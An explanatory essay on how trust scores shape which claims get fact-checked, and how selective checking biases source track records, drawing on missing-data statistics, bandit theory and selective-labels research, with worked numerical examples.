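# Selective labels and missing track records: what happens when trust decides which claims get checked

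## How a track record is made, and why parts of it are missing

People and computer systems often decide how far to believe a source by how its earlier claims turned out. A source is anything that makes claims, such as a person, a news outlet, a website or an AI system. A check is an investigation that labels one claim true or false, and a source's record is the set of labels its claims have received. Most claims are never checked, so the record covers only a sample of what the source has published, and the people who chose that sample often had the source's reputation in mind.

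Two hypothetical sources, A and B, each publish 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true, so both are 80% accurate. Readers trust A and distrust B. Fact-checkers investigate 200 of A's claims and 10 of B's. If they pick at random, they should find about 160 true claims in A's sample and 8 in B's, which is 80% of each. But luck affects B's result far more. A random sample of ten claims from B has about a one in eight chance of containing six or fewer true ones, while a random sample of 200 from A is almost never as low as 60% true.

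### The cycle

The gap between 200 checks and 10 can arise without anyone intending it. A reader, an editor or a ranking system has a trust score for each source, which is a numerical estimate of how accurate its claims will be. The score governs exposure, meaning how often people see, read or use the source's claims. For example, a feed puts A's claims near the top and B's further down, where few people scroll. Exposure then affects checking, because people mostly check what they have seen, what others are repeating, or what someone has complained about. Each finished check adds a label to the record, and whoever keeps the score uses the record to update it. The new score then governs the exposure of the source's next thousand claims.

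At this pace, B has to publish 20,000 claims to build the record that A builds with 1,000. If B's first ten checks happen to go badly, its score and exposure fall. The later checks that would have shown that the bad start was bad luck then come late or never, so such scores are biased downward on average.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, openly considers exposure when it decides which claims to check. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) lists the charity's criteria. One is whether a claim has been shared widely online or could reach a large audience through print, broadcasting or political candidates. Another is whether it bears on a current public debate, and such claims typically come from major politicians and media outlets. Full Fact also considers posts flagged by Facebook and Instagram users, who can only flag posts that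 have reached them. These criteria are a sensible way to use a small staff's time, but they also mean that few of an obscure source's claims will be checked.

Distrust can also lead to more checking. Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, explained that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking newsroom, tends to check more statements from a person or party that has made a series of inaccurate ones, and fewer from opponents who have made fewer inaccurate statements. B in the example is distrusted and little seen, but a distrusted president is seen constantly and may end up with a very long record. In both cases, the results of past checks affect the chance of another check. Holan added that the running totals don't affect how PolitiFact rates the next statement. Even if that is true and every verdict is sound, the totals can still give a poor picture of everything the person has said.

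### Three ways for a label to be missing

For any claim, let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let C be 1 if someone checks it and 0 if not. The checking probability, which statisticians call the propensity, is the chance that C is 1. It averages 0.2 over A's claims and 0.01 over B's. Let X be everything on file about the claim except the verdict, such as its source, topic, date and number of views. A reader judging B wants to know P(Y = 1), the share of all B's claims that are true. The record gives only P(Y = 1 | C = 1), the share of checked claims that are true, or checked-only accuracy. The gap between the two depends on why the other labels are missing.

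The standard way to sort those reasons goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing and analyse what is left. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits him with a division into three categories, but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that the 1976 paper defined "missing at random" and never mentioned "missing completely at random", a term that later writers made standard.

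Labels are missing completely at random when every claim has the same chance of being checked, whatever its content and whether or not it is true. For example, a checker might draw ten of B's 1,000 claims from a hat. That gives few labels, but the selection is unbiased. If the claims of A and B are pooled, the condition fails, because a claim from A is twenty times as likely to be checked as one from B.

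Labels are missing at random, a confusing name for a weaker condition, when the chance of a check depends only on things on file. In symbols, P(C = 1 | X, Y) = P(C = 1 | X). Suppose that 200 of A's claims concern health and only half of those are true, while 700 of the other 800 are true. A checker who worries about health investigates 60% of the health claims and 10% of the rest, choosing at random within each topic. Of the 120 health claims checked, about 60 are true, and of the 80 others checked, about 70 are true. Accuracy among checked claims is therefore about 130 out of 200, or 65%, although A's overall accuracy is 80%. But the rate within each topic is right, and the topics are on file, so an analyst can recover the 80% by weighting each topic's rate by its share of all A's claims.

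Labels are missing not at random when the chance of a check still depends on Y after accounting for X. For example, an experienced checker may skim a hundred claims on the same topic and pick the five that seem wrong. If the checker's hunches are better than chance and nobody recorded them, false claims will be overrepresented among the labels, and the file will contain nothing that could be used to correct for this.

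Labels can also go missing after a claim is checked, because whether a check is published can depend on its verdict. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that fact-checkers drop some investigations that are inconclusive or find no misinformation, which biases published checks towards false and misleading claims. Their study included 112 published checks of content with some suspected AI involvement, and every claim checked was false in some way. An outside reader who used a collection like that to score sources would give all of them zero.

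One can rarely tell from a record alone which of these situations produced it. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, note that the assumption that selection depended only on recorded features can't be tested directly from the data. Such a test would need the missing labels.

### What the cycle does to the labels

The trust cycle ties checking to how accurate a source looks, but whether this makes the labels "missing not at random" depends on what the platform records. Suppose the platform logs every trust score, the score depends only on past labels and a known starting value, and checkers choose blindly among a source's claims. Then the chance of a check depends only on recorded information, and the labels are missing at random.

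Rubin's conditions for ignoring how the checks came about differ for two kinds of analyst. The first is a Bayesian, who starts with a prior (a belief about B's accuracy held before any checks) and updates it on the labels. This analyst can ignore the checking process if the labels are missing at random and the parameter behind the missingness is "distinct" from the one under study, which roughly means that knowing one would give no information about the other. For this analyst, the cycle makes the answer about B less certain but doesn't distort it. The second analyst takes checked-only accuracy at face value and asks how it would behave over many repetitions. In that case Rubin also requires the observed data to be "observed at random", and the cycle breaks this requirement because the labels already collected affect how many more will arrive.

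Distinctness can also fail. If the editor who first gave B a low score knew something damaging about B and kept it out of the file, then B's lack of checks is evidence about B.

Seaman and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "missing at random". Rubin's original condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while a stronger one covers every pattern that could have occurred. They describe a disagreement between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, over a data set with no gaps. Heitjan called the data missing at random, but Diggle disagreed because values could have gone missing for reasons connected with the values themselves. Similarly, a checker who usually skips plausible claims might happen to check all of a source's claims one month. That month's record is complete and fine to use. But a platform that plans to keep the same checker should care about the stronger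 condition, because the checker may go back to skipping plausible claims in later months.

### Where the name "selective labels" comes from

Machine-learning researchers met the same difficulty in the courts. They use the word "label" for the known outcome of a case, which a model learns to predict. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge released the defendant. Outcomes are therefore known only for the people judges chose to release. To compare algorithms with judges despite this gap, the paper proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences between judges.

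*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) states the problem formally. An analyst who trains a model on released defendants wants to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome given what is on file. The model instead learns P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the human decision allowed the outcome to be seen. With C in place of D, this second probability is checked-only accuracy, calculated separately for each kind of claim.

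The researchers' own data came from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data show whether a child was later placed outside the home only for the reports that workers chose to investigate. The researchers also made a partly artificial version of the data, in which they set the labels themselves. In this version, a model trained only on cases with known outcomes did badly on the cases that workers had confidently turned away, and tests on the cases with known outcomes did not reveal the failure.

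*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same pattern in other fields, including medical testing, hiring, credit, financial auditing and social media moderation. Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind explained in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that in such cases, the data available for judging a new system were gathered under the system it is supposed to improve on. Ulichney and Coston treat selective labels as a special case of missing data, and consider the labels missing at random whenever the decision used only recorded features.

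Source checking fits this description in the main respect, because an earlier judgement about how a case will turn out determines whether anyone finds out. But an unchecked claim from B is already true or false, so someone can still check it later, with some effort, as long as the evidence survives. This isn't possible when a judge detains a defendant, because what the defendant would have done on release never happens.

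Prostate cancer testing is a closer match. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the definitive test, only to men whose blood level of a protein called PSA exceeds a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. A biopsy would show whether the men below the threshold have cancer, but hardly any of them get one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses this as its typical example of verification bias. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving unverified patients out of the calculation makes a test look better than it is at detecting disease and worse than it is at clearing healthy people. This is because most of the cancers the blood test missed, and most of the healthy men it correctly cleared, are among the men without biopsies.

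Courts also differ from source checking because the law can prevent some kinds of case from ever getting a label. Most statistical corrections need overlap, also called positivity, which means that every kind of case has some chance of a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels. They give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. No sample of released defendants, however large, will include people whom every judge must detain. Fact-checkers can also leave a kind of claim entirely unchecked, but usually no law requires this, and they can choose to give every claim a small chance of being checked.

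### Three reasons a score stays low

Suppose B's trust score has been low for years. Any of three things may be keeping it there, and they call for different remedies.

B may have too few checks to move its score far from the prior. Suppose a rater starts both sources at 50% and gives that belief the weight of 20 imaginary checks, ten true and ten false. A's 160 true labels out of 200 bring its score to 170/220, or 77%. B's 8 out of 10 bring its score to 18/30, or 60%. B's 80% record is exactly right in this case, but B trails A by 17 points. Another 190 blind checks at the same 80% rate would close the gap.

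The record may also be biased downward, and then more checks of the same kind make the score less accurate. Suppose checkers investigate only those of B's claims that readers have flagged, and 40% of the flagged claims prove true. After ten checks, the same rater puts B at 14/30, or 47%. After 200, the score is 90/220, or 41%, which is further from B's true rate of 80% but appears to rest on much more evidence. An accurate score for B requires checks chosen in a different way, or a correction for how people chose the existing ones.

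Or B may have no record at all, and the rater treats that as a bad record. When none of B's claims have been checked, its accuracy is unknown, yet AI systems sometimes treat it as close to 0%. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reproduces an answer in which Meta's language model Llama 3.3 rated a little-known website low on the grounds that it could find no information about the site being reputable. Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news sites, also rated the site low, so the model's answer was correct, but the same reasoning would have given a low rating to an accurate newspaper in its first week.

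## How early bad results keep a trust score low

Suppose an editor tests each new source by having three of its claims checked. If at least two are true, the editor keeps using the source and having its claims checked. If not, the editor drops the source and never has it checked again. The checkers pick claims at random and label each one correctly.

A source that is 80% accurate has a 0.104 probability of failing this trial. The probability that all three claims are false is 0.2³, or 0.008, and the probability that exactly one is true is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.096. Out of 1,000 such sources, the editor would drop about 104, 96 of them with a score of 33% and 8 with a score of zero.

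At the end of the trial, the 1,000 scores still average 80%. The 896 sources that passed average about 86%, because some of them passed by luck, and the 104 that failed average about 31%. The editor then checks the sources that passed many more times, and their scores settle at 80%. The failed sources' scores don't change. The average of all 1,000 final scores is therefore 0.896 × 80% + 0.104 × 31%, or about 75%.

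Bad sources can also pass the trial. One that is only 50% accurate passes half the time. But the editor keeps checking it, so its score soon falls to about 50%, and the editor can drop it. If a good source fails the trial, the editor stops checking it, so its score stays low.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on a stove lid again, hot or cold. They wanted to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change, which is usually attributed to character or culture. They showed that a learner with no such dislike, who repeats whatever has worked, becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options.

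They found that the bias shrinks when the learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory, though the learner then also stays longer with options that really are bad. The editor faces the same tradeoff. If the editor drops a source only when all three trial claims are false, an 80% accurate source fails 0.8% of the time instead of 10.4%. But a source that is only 30% accurate passes 66% of the time, up from 22%.

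Denrell later applied the idea to people's opinions of each other in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), which argues that a bad first impression lasts longer than a good one because it makes another meeting less likely. Bad first impressions are more likely to change between people who meet often whatever they think of each other, such as close neighbours. An overview page, *Hot Stove Effect*, adds that friends and bosses can break the pattern by pushing people into things they would have avoided. By the same logic, a distrusted news agency has a better chance of regaining trust if the newspapers its critics already read keep quoting it.

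### When distrust only reduces checking

Few platforms cut a source off completely after three checks. More often, a low score means fewer checks. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the bias persists even when checks only become less frequent.

In his simplest model, a learner takes two rounds of samples from one option. Each result is a random draw from a normal distribution with a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The learner draws k results in the first round and averages them. If this average is above a cut-off c, the learner draws a high number of further results, h. Otherwise the learner draws a low number, l. The final estimate is the plain average of everything from both rounds. Because the true mean is zero, the expected value of that estimate is the bias:

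bias = −[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × exp(−c²k / 2σ²)

The sign of the bias depends on h − l. The bias is negative if a good start brings more samples than a bad one, and zero if both bring the same number. Noisier results increase the size of the bias. The last factor equals 1 when the cut-off is at the true mean and shrinks as the cut-off moves away in either direction, because the first-round average then falls on the same side of the cut-off nearly every time and the size of the second sample hardly varies.

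In Denrell's example, a first round of two draws is followed by ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is negative. With a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of final averages are below the true mean of 0. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large, at −0.705, but the share of averages that are too low hardly changes.

A learner's first two draws are as likely to average +1 as −1. A learner who starts at +1 takes ten more draws, which add zero on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner who starts at −1 takes only one more draw, so the expected final average is −2/3, or about −0.67. Both averages are expected to move towards the true value of zero, but the unlucky learner has much less new evidence to dilute the bad start.

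If the first round has k results and the second has m, the first round's share of the final record is w = k/(k + m). Given the first-round average, the expected final average is the true average plus w times the first round's error. When good starts attract more checks, w is smaller for errors in the source's favour than for errors against it, so the errors don't cancel when averaged over many sources. Denrell proved that the final average is too low in expectation for any distribution of results, provided that the second sample keeps growing as the first-round average rises. He proved the same for a running score that gives extra weight to the latest result, which a platform might use to reduce the effect of a source's older results.

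The editor can soften the trial in the same way. If sources that pass get 97 more checks and sources that fail get 3 more, the average final score for 80% accurate sources is about 77.6%. This shortfall of 2.4 points is roughly half that of the original rule. The average score of the failed sources rises from 31% to 55%, and further checks would bring it closer to 80%.

If low scores attract more checks than high ones, the bias is upward instead of downward. PolitiFact's habit of checking more statements from people with a run of inaccurate ones has this effect, leaving aside how it picks the statements. If the editor gives 97 more checks to sources that fail the trial and only 3 to those that pass, the average final score of an 80% accurate source is about 82.4%, because sources that pass by luck get too few further checks to correct their scores.

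### Sources that compete for checks

In Denrell's model, how often a source is sampled depends on that source's own results. But a newsroom with a fixed number of staff has to compare sources, because checking one source's claim may mean one fewer check for another. Statisticians study such choices as "bandit" problems, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the one picked. Here, picking an option means checking a claim from that source, and the payoff is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

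Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, proved that under two conditions the sample average of every option (here, every source) is too low in expectation, or at best unbiased. The first condition, Exploit, requires that if a source would get the next check with one record, it would also get it with a better record of the same length, everything else being equal. The second, Independence of Irrelevant Options, requires that when a source does not get the next check, its record does not affect which other source does. An editor who reacts to a false story in one newspaper by checking other papers with the same owner would break this second condition. With only two sources, the theorem needs only Exploit.

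The bias is zero only if a source's number of checks doesn't depend on its own results. Many standard methods meet both conditions for the bias, including the greedy method, which always picks the option with the best average so far, and epsilon-greedy, which does the same but makes a small share of its picks at random. A few random checks therefore don't make the plain average of all checks unbiased.

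The researchers worked out the smallest case by hand. An editor checks one claim from source 1 and one from source 2, then gives a third check to the source with the better result. Source 1 wins ties. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the two sources' true accuracies, the biases are:

- source 1: −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂
- source 2: −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

When both sources are 80% accurate, these come to −0.064 and −0.016, so the expected scores are 73.6% and 78.4%, even though the sources are equally good and every check is sound.

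The source that wins ties has the larger bias. Source 1 misses the third check only when its own claim is false and source 2's is true, which has a probability of 0.16. It then keeps a score of zero, while a second check dilutes all its other first results, including every good one. Source 2 usually keeps the result of its single check, good or bad, and a single check is right on average. Its score is biased only because it gets a second check when its first claim is true and source 1's is false, and that check can lower its perfect score but not raise it. The size of the bias depends on how strongly a result affects the chance of another check. Source 2's record is still less reliable, because it usually contains a single label.

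### When the bias goes the other way

The theorem of Nie and colleagues covers a source chosen in advance and judged at a time fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, studied the bias without those restrictions. They started from a formula in which the bias of a source's average equals minus the covariance between that average and the source's number of checks, divided by the expected number of checks. For source 1 above, the covariance is about 0.118 and the expected number of checks is 1.84, which gives a bias of −0.064 again.

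A rule for when to stop checking can make the covariance negative and the bias positive. Suppose a checker checks a source's claims until one proves true, then stops and publishes the score. Shorter records then tend to have higher scores. For a source that is 80% accurate, the formula in the paper gives an expected score of about 89%.

Choosing which source to report has a similar effect. If ten sources are each 80% accurate and each gets ten random checks, the best of the ten scores averages about 97%. The top score in a ranking of sources therefore tends to overstate that source's accuracy, even if the checkers treated all the sources alike.

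When results affect all three decisions (whom to check, when to stop and whom to report), the net bias can have either sign. Shin and colleagues proved that for one bandit method, lil'UCB, which searches for the best option and then reports it, the reported average is always biased upward. They called the title of the 2018 paper misleading for practitioners. But the two results apply to different questions. A reader who looks up one named newspaper on a fixed date risks seeing a score that is too low, if good results bring more checks, while a reader who asks for the most accurate newspaper risks seeing one that is too high.

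### What a Bayesian would believe

These errors come partly from using plain averages, which take a score of one out of three at face value. A Bayesian reader avoids that part of the problem by starting from a prior and adjusting it only a little after three checks.

Suppose a Bayesian reader knows that the accuracies of a large group of sources are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The reader checks one claim from each source. If the claim is true, the reader checks enough further claims to learn that source's accuracy almost exactly. If it is false, the reader stops checking that source.

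Half the sources fail the first check, and the reader's estimate for each of these is 33%. The other half have an average accuracy of 67%. The reader's estimates average 50%, which is also the average accuracy of the whole group. But the estimate is below 50% for every source that failed and for a quarter of those that passed. That is 62.5% of all sources, although only half have an accuracy below 50%.

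Denrell proved both parts in more general settings. The average belief equals the prior mean no matter how the learner chooses the size of the second sample, because a rational learner who expected more checks to raise the estimate would already have raised it. But when the results and the prior are both normally distributed and a better first impression leads to more sampling, more than half of learners end up below the prior mean. In his simulations, learners drew two results, then ten more after a good first impression or one more after a bad one. When the results had the same variance as the prior, 53.4% ended up below the prior mean, and when the results had five times that variance, 57.7% did.

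Learners with a low opinion of an option have seen few results, so their beliefs stay fairly close to the prior. Those with a high opinion have seen many results, so their beliefs can move further from it. A smaller number of large increases therefore balances a larger number of small decreases. Most of the learners think the option is worse than average, even though none of them reasoned badly.

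A reader who is right on average across sources can still be wrong about a given source. In the example above, an 80% accurate source has a one in five chance of failing its only check and staying at 33%, so its expected estimate is about 71%. A 20% accurate source has an expected estimate of about 31%. The reader underrates good sources and overrates bad ones, and the two errors cancel across the group. A quarter of the sources stuck at 33% are more than 50% accurate, and the reader will never find out which. The estimates are also right on average only if the prior matches the real spread of accuracies.

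### Loops that slow learning and loops that stop it

Any of these errors will eventually go away if the distrusted source keeps getting checked. Even with one check for every twenty that a trusted source gets, its average will approach its true accuracy, though much more slowly. If the checks stop, the error becomes permanent.

Some bandit methods guarantee that every option keeps getting tried. UCB1, a standard one, ranks each option by its average reward plus a bonus, √(2 log t / n), where t is the total number of picks so far and n is the number of times that option has been picked. While an option goes unpicked, its n stays the same and t keeps growing, so its bonus rises until it is picked again.

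Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated how much bias remains under methods of this kind. For an option that is clearly not the best, the bias is roughly inversely proportional to its number of samples, and they conclude that the small sample is a bigger problem than the bias. Options tied for best have the largest bias relative to their number of samples, because the method keeps switching between them in response to chance results. Even this bias can be small. For two 80% accurate sources that share 10,000 checks, the formula gives a bias of about 0.05 percentage points, or a tenth of the standard error. Methods that explore more have less bias, but they use more checks on inferior options.

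The greedy method has no bonus, and it can get stuck. Suppose source A is 80% accurate and source C is 60% accurate. An editor checks one claim from each, then checks only the source with the higher score. With probability 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, A's claim is false and C's is true. A's score is then zero, while C's score can never fall to zero because C has one true claim on record, so the editor never checks A again.

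The greedy method can still get stuck after a longer trial, because the better source can end the trial behind, and stay behind, without failing every check. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who arrive one at a time, see all past reviews, and choose between two products. If each customer picks the product with the higher average rating, the chance that nobody ever picks the better product again is at least of the order of 1/√N, where N is the number of initial reviews of each product. This holds when the gap in quality is small compared with the noise in N reviews, and halving the bound then takes four times as many initial reviews. When the gap is large, the bound falls much faster.

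When two products differ only slightly in quality, each customer who chooses the worse one loses little, but the maker of the better one can lose much more. For example, a newspaper that is two points more accurate than its rival could lose nearly all its exposure and be left with its low score.

The same study found that pessimistic customers, who mark down products with few reviews, do no better than neutral ones. Moderate optimism lowers the chance of failure but doesn't remove it. Even a small share of optimistic customers produces enough new reviews to help all the others.

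Someone who uses an AI system for a whole afternoon has a reason to try more than one way of prompting it, but such experiments may not be enough to keep new evidence coming. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models users who each make several choices in a row, plan them optimally as Bayesians, and can see all past results. Each user explores a little for their own benefit, but for every fixed number of choices per user, there is still a probability above zero that the group gives up on the better option for good. A user with ten choices will try a doubtful option only if it might improve their results within those ten, and after enough bad results that no longer seems likely.

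A group in this state may see no sign of a mistake. The proof in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) relies on two events: early samples mislead the learner about the other options, and the chosen option then performs about as well as the learner expects. All later data fit the learner's beliefs because the learner no longer tries the options whose results would contradict them.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins cite earlier results showing that greedy learning can succeed when people's circumstances differ enough and what one person learns carries over to others, or when there is a very large number of nearly equal options. For example, a newspaper that most readers have stopped reading may still have a specialist audience that reads it closely and reports what it finds. Whether this is enough to correct the newspaper's trust score depends on whether the specialists' checks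 reach the shared record.

A trust score can also stay low when the chance of a check never reaches zero. Suppose a ranking system halves a disliked source's exposure every month, and its expected number of checks also halves, from one this month to a half next month and a quarter the month after. Even if the source publishes for fifty years, it can expect only about two checks in total. An audit floor prevents this by giving every claim a fixed minimum chance of being checked.

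### Models retrained only on accepted cases

Many trust scores come from a model that predicts accuracy from a source's features, such as its age, topic or language. A source can then get a low score because it resembles others that were inaccurate. If people check only the sources with high scores, the labels are selective, as in the bail cases. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that selective labels create a feedback loop only if someone uses the observed outcomes to retrain or validate the model. A lender that never updates its model can make the same mistakes for years, but the missing outcomes don't cause new mistakes.

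Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, showed how an unlucky initial sample can lead a model to reject an entire group. Their model accepts cases with a predicted value above a cut-off, gets outcomes only for those, and is refitted after each round. One case in ten belongs to a group that shares no features with the others, so the model can learn nothing about it from the rest of the data. If the group's true value is only slightly above the cut-off, there is a substantial chance that the estimate from the initial sample falls below it. The model then rejects the whole group and may never get another outcome from it, and the total loss grows in proportion to time.

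For example, a platform might show only sources with a predicted accuracy of at least 75%. Its first data include checks of 25 random claims from community newsletters, which are in fact 80% accurate. There is about a 22% chance that 18 or fewer of those claims prove true, which would put the estimate at 72% or lower. If that happens and the platform checks only what it shows, it will hide all community newsletters from then on, including those that had not yet published anything when the checks took place.

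Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that a single round of retraining can take a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. They study models whose decisions change the population they are applied to, as when repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score or defaulting lowers it. Earlier work had shown that repeatedly retraining such models on fresh data can lead to a stable model, but it assumed that the analyst sees everyone's outcome.

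Their counterexample needs no change in the population. In a version with news outlets, 90% of claims come from local outlets and 10% from national ones, and all the claims are true. The model has one setting, between 0 and some maximum. At 0, it predicts a 50% chance of truth for both kinds of outlet. Higher settings raise the prediction for national outlets and lower it for local ones by the same amount. With labels for all claims, the best setting is 0, because the local outlets far outnumber the national ones. But if the platform starts with any setting above 0, however small, and accepts only claims with a predicted chance of at least 50%, it gets labels only for national outlets. Those labels are all "true", so retraining pushes the setting to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives claims from local outlets a 0.7% chance of being true, even though they all are.

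This model is deliberately crude, since it can't raise its prediction for one kind of outlet without lowering it for the other. A model with a separate estimate for each kind would simply have no new data on local outlets. The example proves that the damage has no limit below the maximum setting, but it doesn't show how large it usually is.

The researchers also simulated a lender that retrains its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round. Training only on accepted applicants left the model further from the one full information would give than the researchers' method did. Reusing data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly, because those data also came from accepted applicants. The researchers' method keeps rejected applicants in the calculation and assumes the worst within a range of plausible repayment rates. To set a narrow range, the lender has to know how much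 repayment can differ between similar applicants. The lender can't learn this from accepted applicants alone, so in one experiment the researchers estimated it from a small number of applicants accepted at random.

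## What unchecked claims do to a measured accuracy rate

The editor who drops sources after three checks has those three claims picked at random, but fact-checkers more often look for claims that seem wrong. If their guesses are better than chance, they check a larger share of a source's false claims than of its true ones, so the record understates the source's accuracy however many checks it contains.

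### The size of the error

Let p be a source's true accuracy, a the chance that someone checks a true claim, and b the chance that someone checks a false one. A share pa of all the source's claims is both true and checked, and a share (1 − p)b is both false and checked. Therefore:

checked-only accuracy = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

If a source makes 800 true claims and 200 false ones, and checkers investigate 5% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, they check 40 true claims and 60 false ones. Even if every verdict is correct, the source's measured accuracy is 40%, half its real accuracy of 80%.

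The arithmetic is easier in odds, the number of true claims for each false one. The source's real odds are 4 to 1, and multiplying them by a/b, or one sixth, gives recorded odds of 2 to 3. Only the ratio of the two checking probabilities matters. If the newsroom doubles its staff and checks 10% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, it will have 200 verdicts instead of 100, but the recorded accuracy will still be 40%.

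The same ratio turns a true accuracy of 95% into a measured 76%, and 50% into 14%. If checkers treated all sources this way, the scores would be wrong but would still rank the sources correctly. But checkers who use a trust score may well treat sources differently, for example by searching a distrusted source for errors and sampling a trusted one more evenly. The 80% accurate source in the example would then rank below a 60% accurate source whose claims they picked at random.

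### Why more checks don't cure it

A short record makes the score imprecise even when checkers draw claims at random. If they draw n claims from a long stream and the source's true accuracy is p, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from p) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% accurate source, that is about 12.6 percentage points with 10 checks and 2.8 points with 200. The error shrinks toward zero as the number of random checks grows.

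More selective checks also reduce the standard error, but the score settles at 40% for a source that is 80% accurate. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50% after 100 checks and from about 37% to 43% after 1,000. A reader who trusts the interval becomes surer of a figure 40 points too low. A single random check of the same source also has a standard error of 40 points, because the score is either 0% or 100%. Judged by the typical size of the error, a long selective record therefore estimates accuracy no better than one random check.

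The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that covers both problems. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied it to an election survey. In the terms used here, it is:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of claims that someone checked, σ is the standard deviation of the true labels (0.4 for an 80% accurate source), and ρ is the correlation between whether a claim was checked and whether it is true. If checkers pick claims at random, ρ differs from zero only by chance. In the example, ρ is −1/3 and f is 0.1, so the error is −1/3 × 3 × 0.4, or −40 percentage points.

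A far smaller correlation can badly distort the measured accuracy rate when checkers cover only a small share of the claims. Imagine an AI system that makes a million claims, 80% of them true, and checkers who investigate 0.9% of the true ones and 1.4% of the false ones. Their preference for false claims looks mild, and the correlation between a claim being true and being checked is only about −0.02. But the measured accuracy across the 10,000 checked claims is 72%. Checking just 25 claims at random would typically produce an error of about the same size, 8 points.

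Pollsters have met this problem on a large scale, where the people who answer a survey are like the claims that get checked. Chooi examined the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 Americans chosen to match the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. Trump voters were still slightly less likely to be in the sample, and the correlation between voting for Trump and being in the sample averaged about −0.0044. Before any weighting, the 4,222 respondents in Texas gave no more information about Trump's share of the vote than about 19 randomly chosen voters would have, and the 85 in Vermont no more than about 12.

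Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared survey estimates with official counts of first-dose COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey that recruited about 250,000 respondents a week through Facebook overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points by May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, had 95% intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

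Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the Facebook survey, which their group at Carnegie Mellon University helped to run. They objected that Meng's framework measures only how well a survey estimates one population figure, and that it doesn't account for wrong answers. Both objections also apply to source records, since some of the gap between a record and the truth may come from mistaken verdicts, and a biased record can still be useful for other purposes, such as detecting change. If the ratio a/b stays at one sixth, a source's record for new claims rises from 40% to 76% when its accuracy improves from 80% to 95%. But the record tracks change reliably only if the ratio is stable. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 points in May, so its trend was wrong as well as its level.

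An analyst who knows the ratio can undo the bias by multiplying the odds in the record by b/a. Chooi tried something similar with the polls, using the average correlation from 2016 to correct the estimates for 2024. The typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both years and because an election eventually reveals how everyone voted, whereas nobody publishes the true labels for all of a source's claims.

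### When the trust cycle is to blame, and when it isn't

The trust cycle changes how many of a source's claims people check, but it doesn't by itself make them check false claims more often than true ones. If a platform sets checking rates from logged verdicts alone and checkers choose blindly among a source's claims, the labels are still missing at random, and a equals b at any given moment.

The chance that the source's eleventh claim gets checked depends on the verdicts for the first ten. Seaman and colleagues note that the simplest definition of "missing at random", which treats each case separately, doesn't apply to such data, although the data can still meet the general definition. *Inverse-Probability-Weighted Kernel Estimation of Regression Derivatives Under Missing-at-Random Responses* (2026) gives a definition for data that arrive in sequence, in which the file on each claim also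 includes everything that happened before it.

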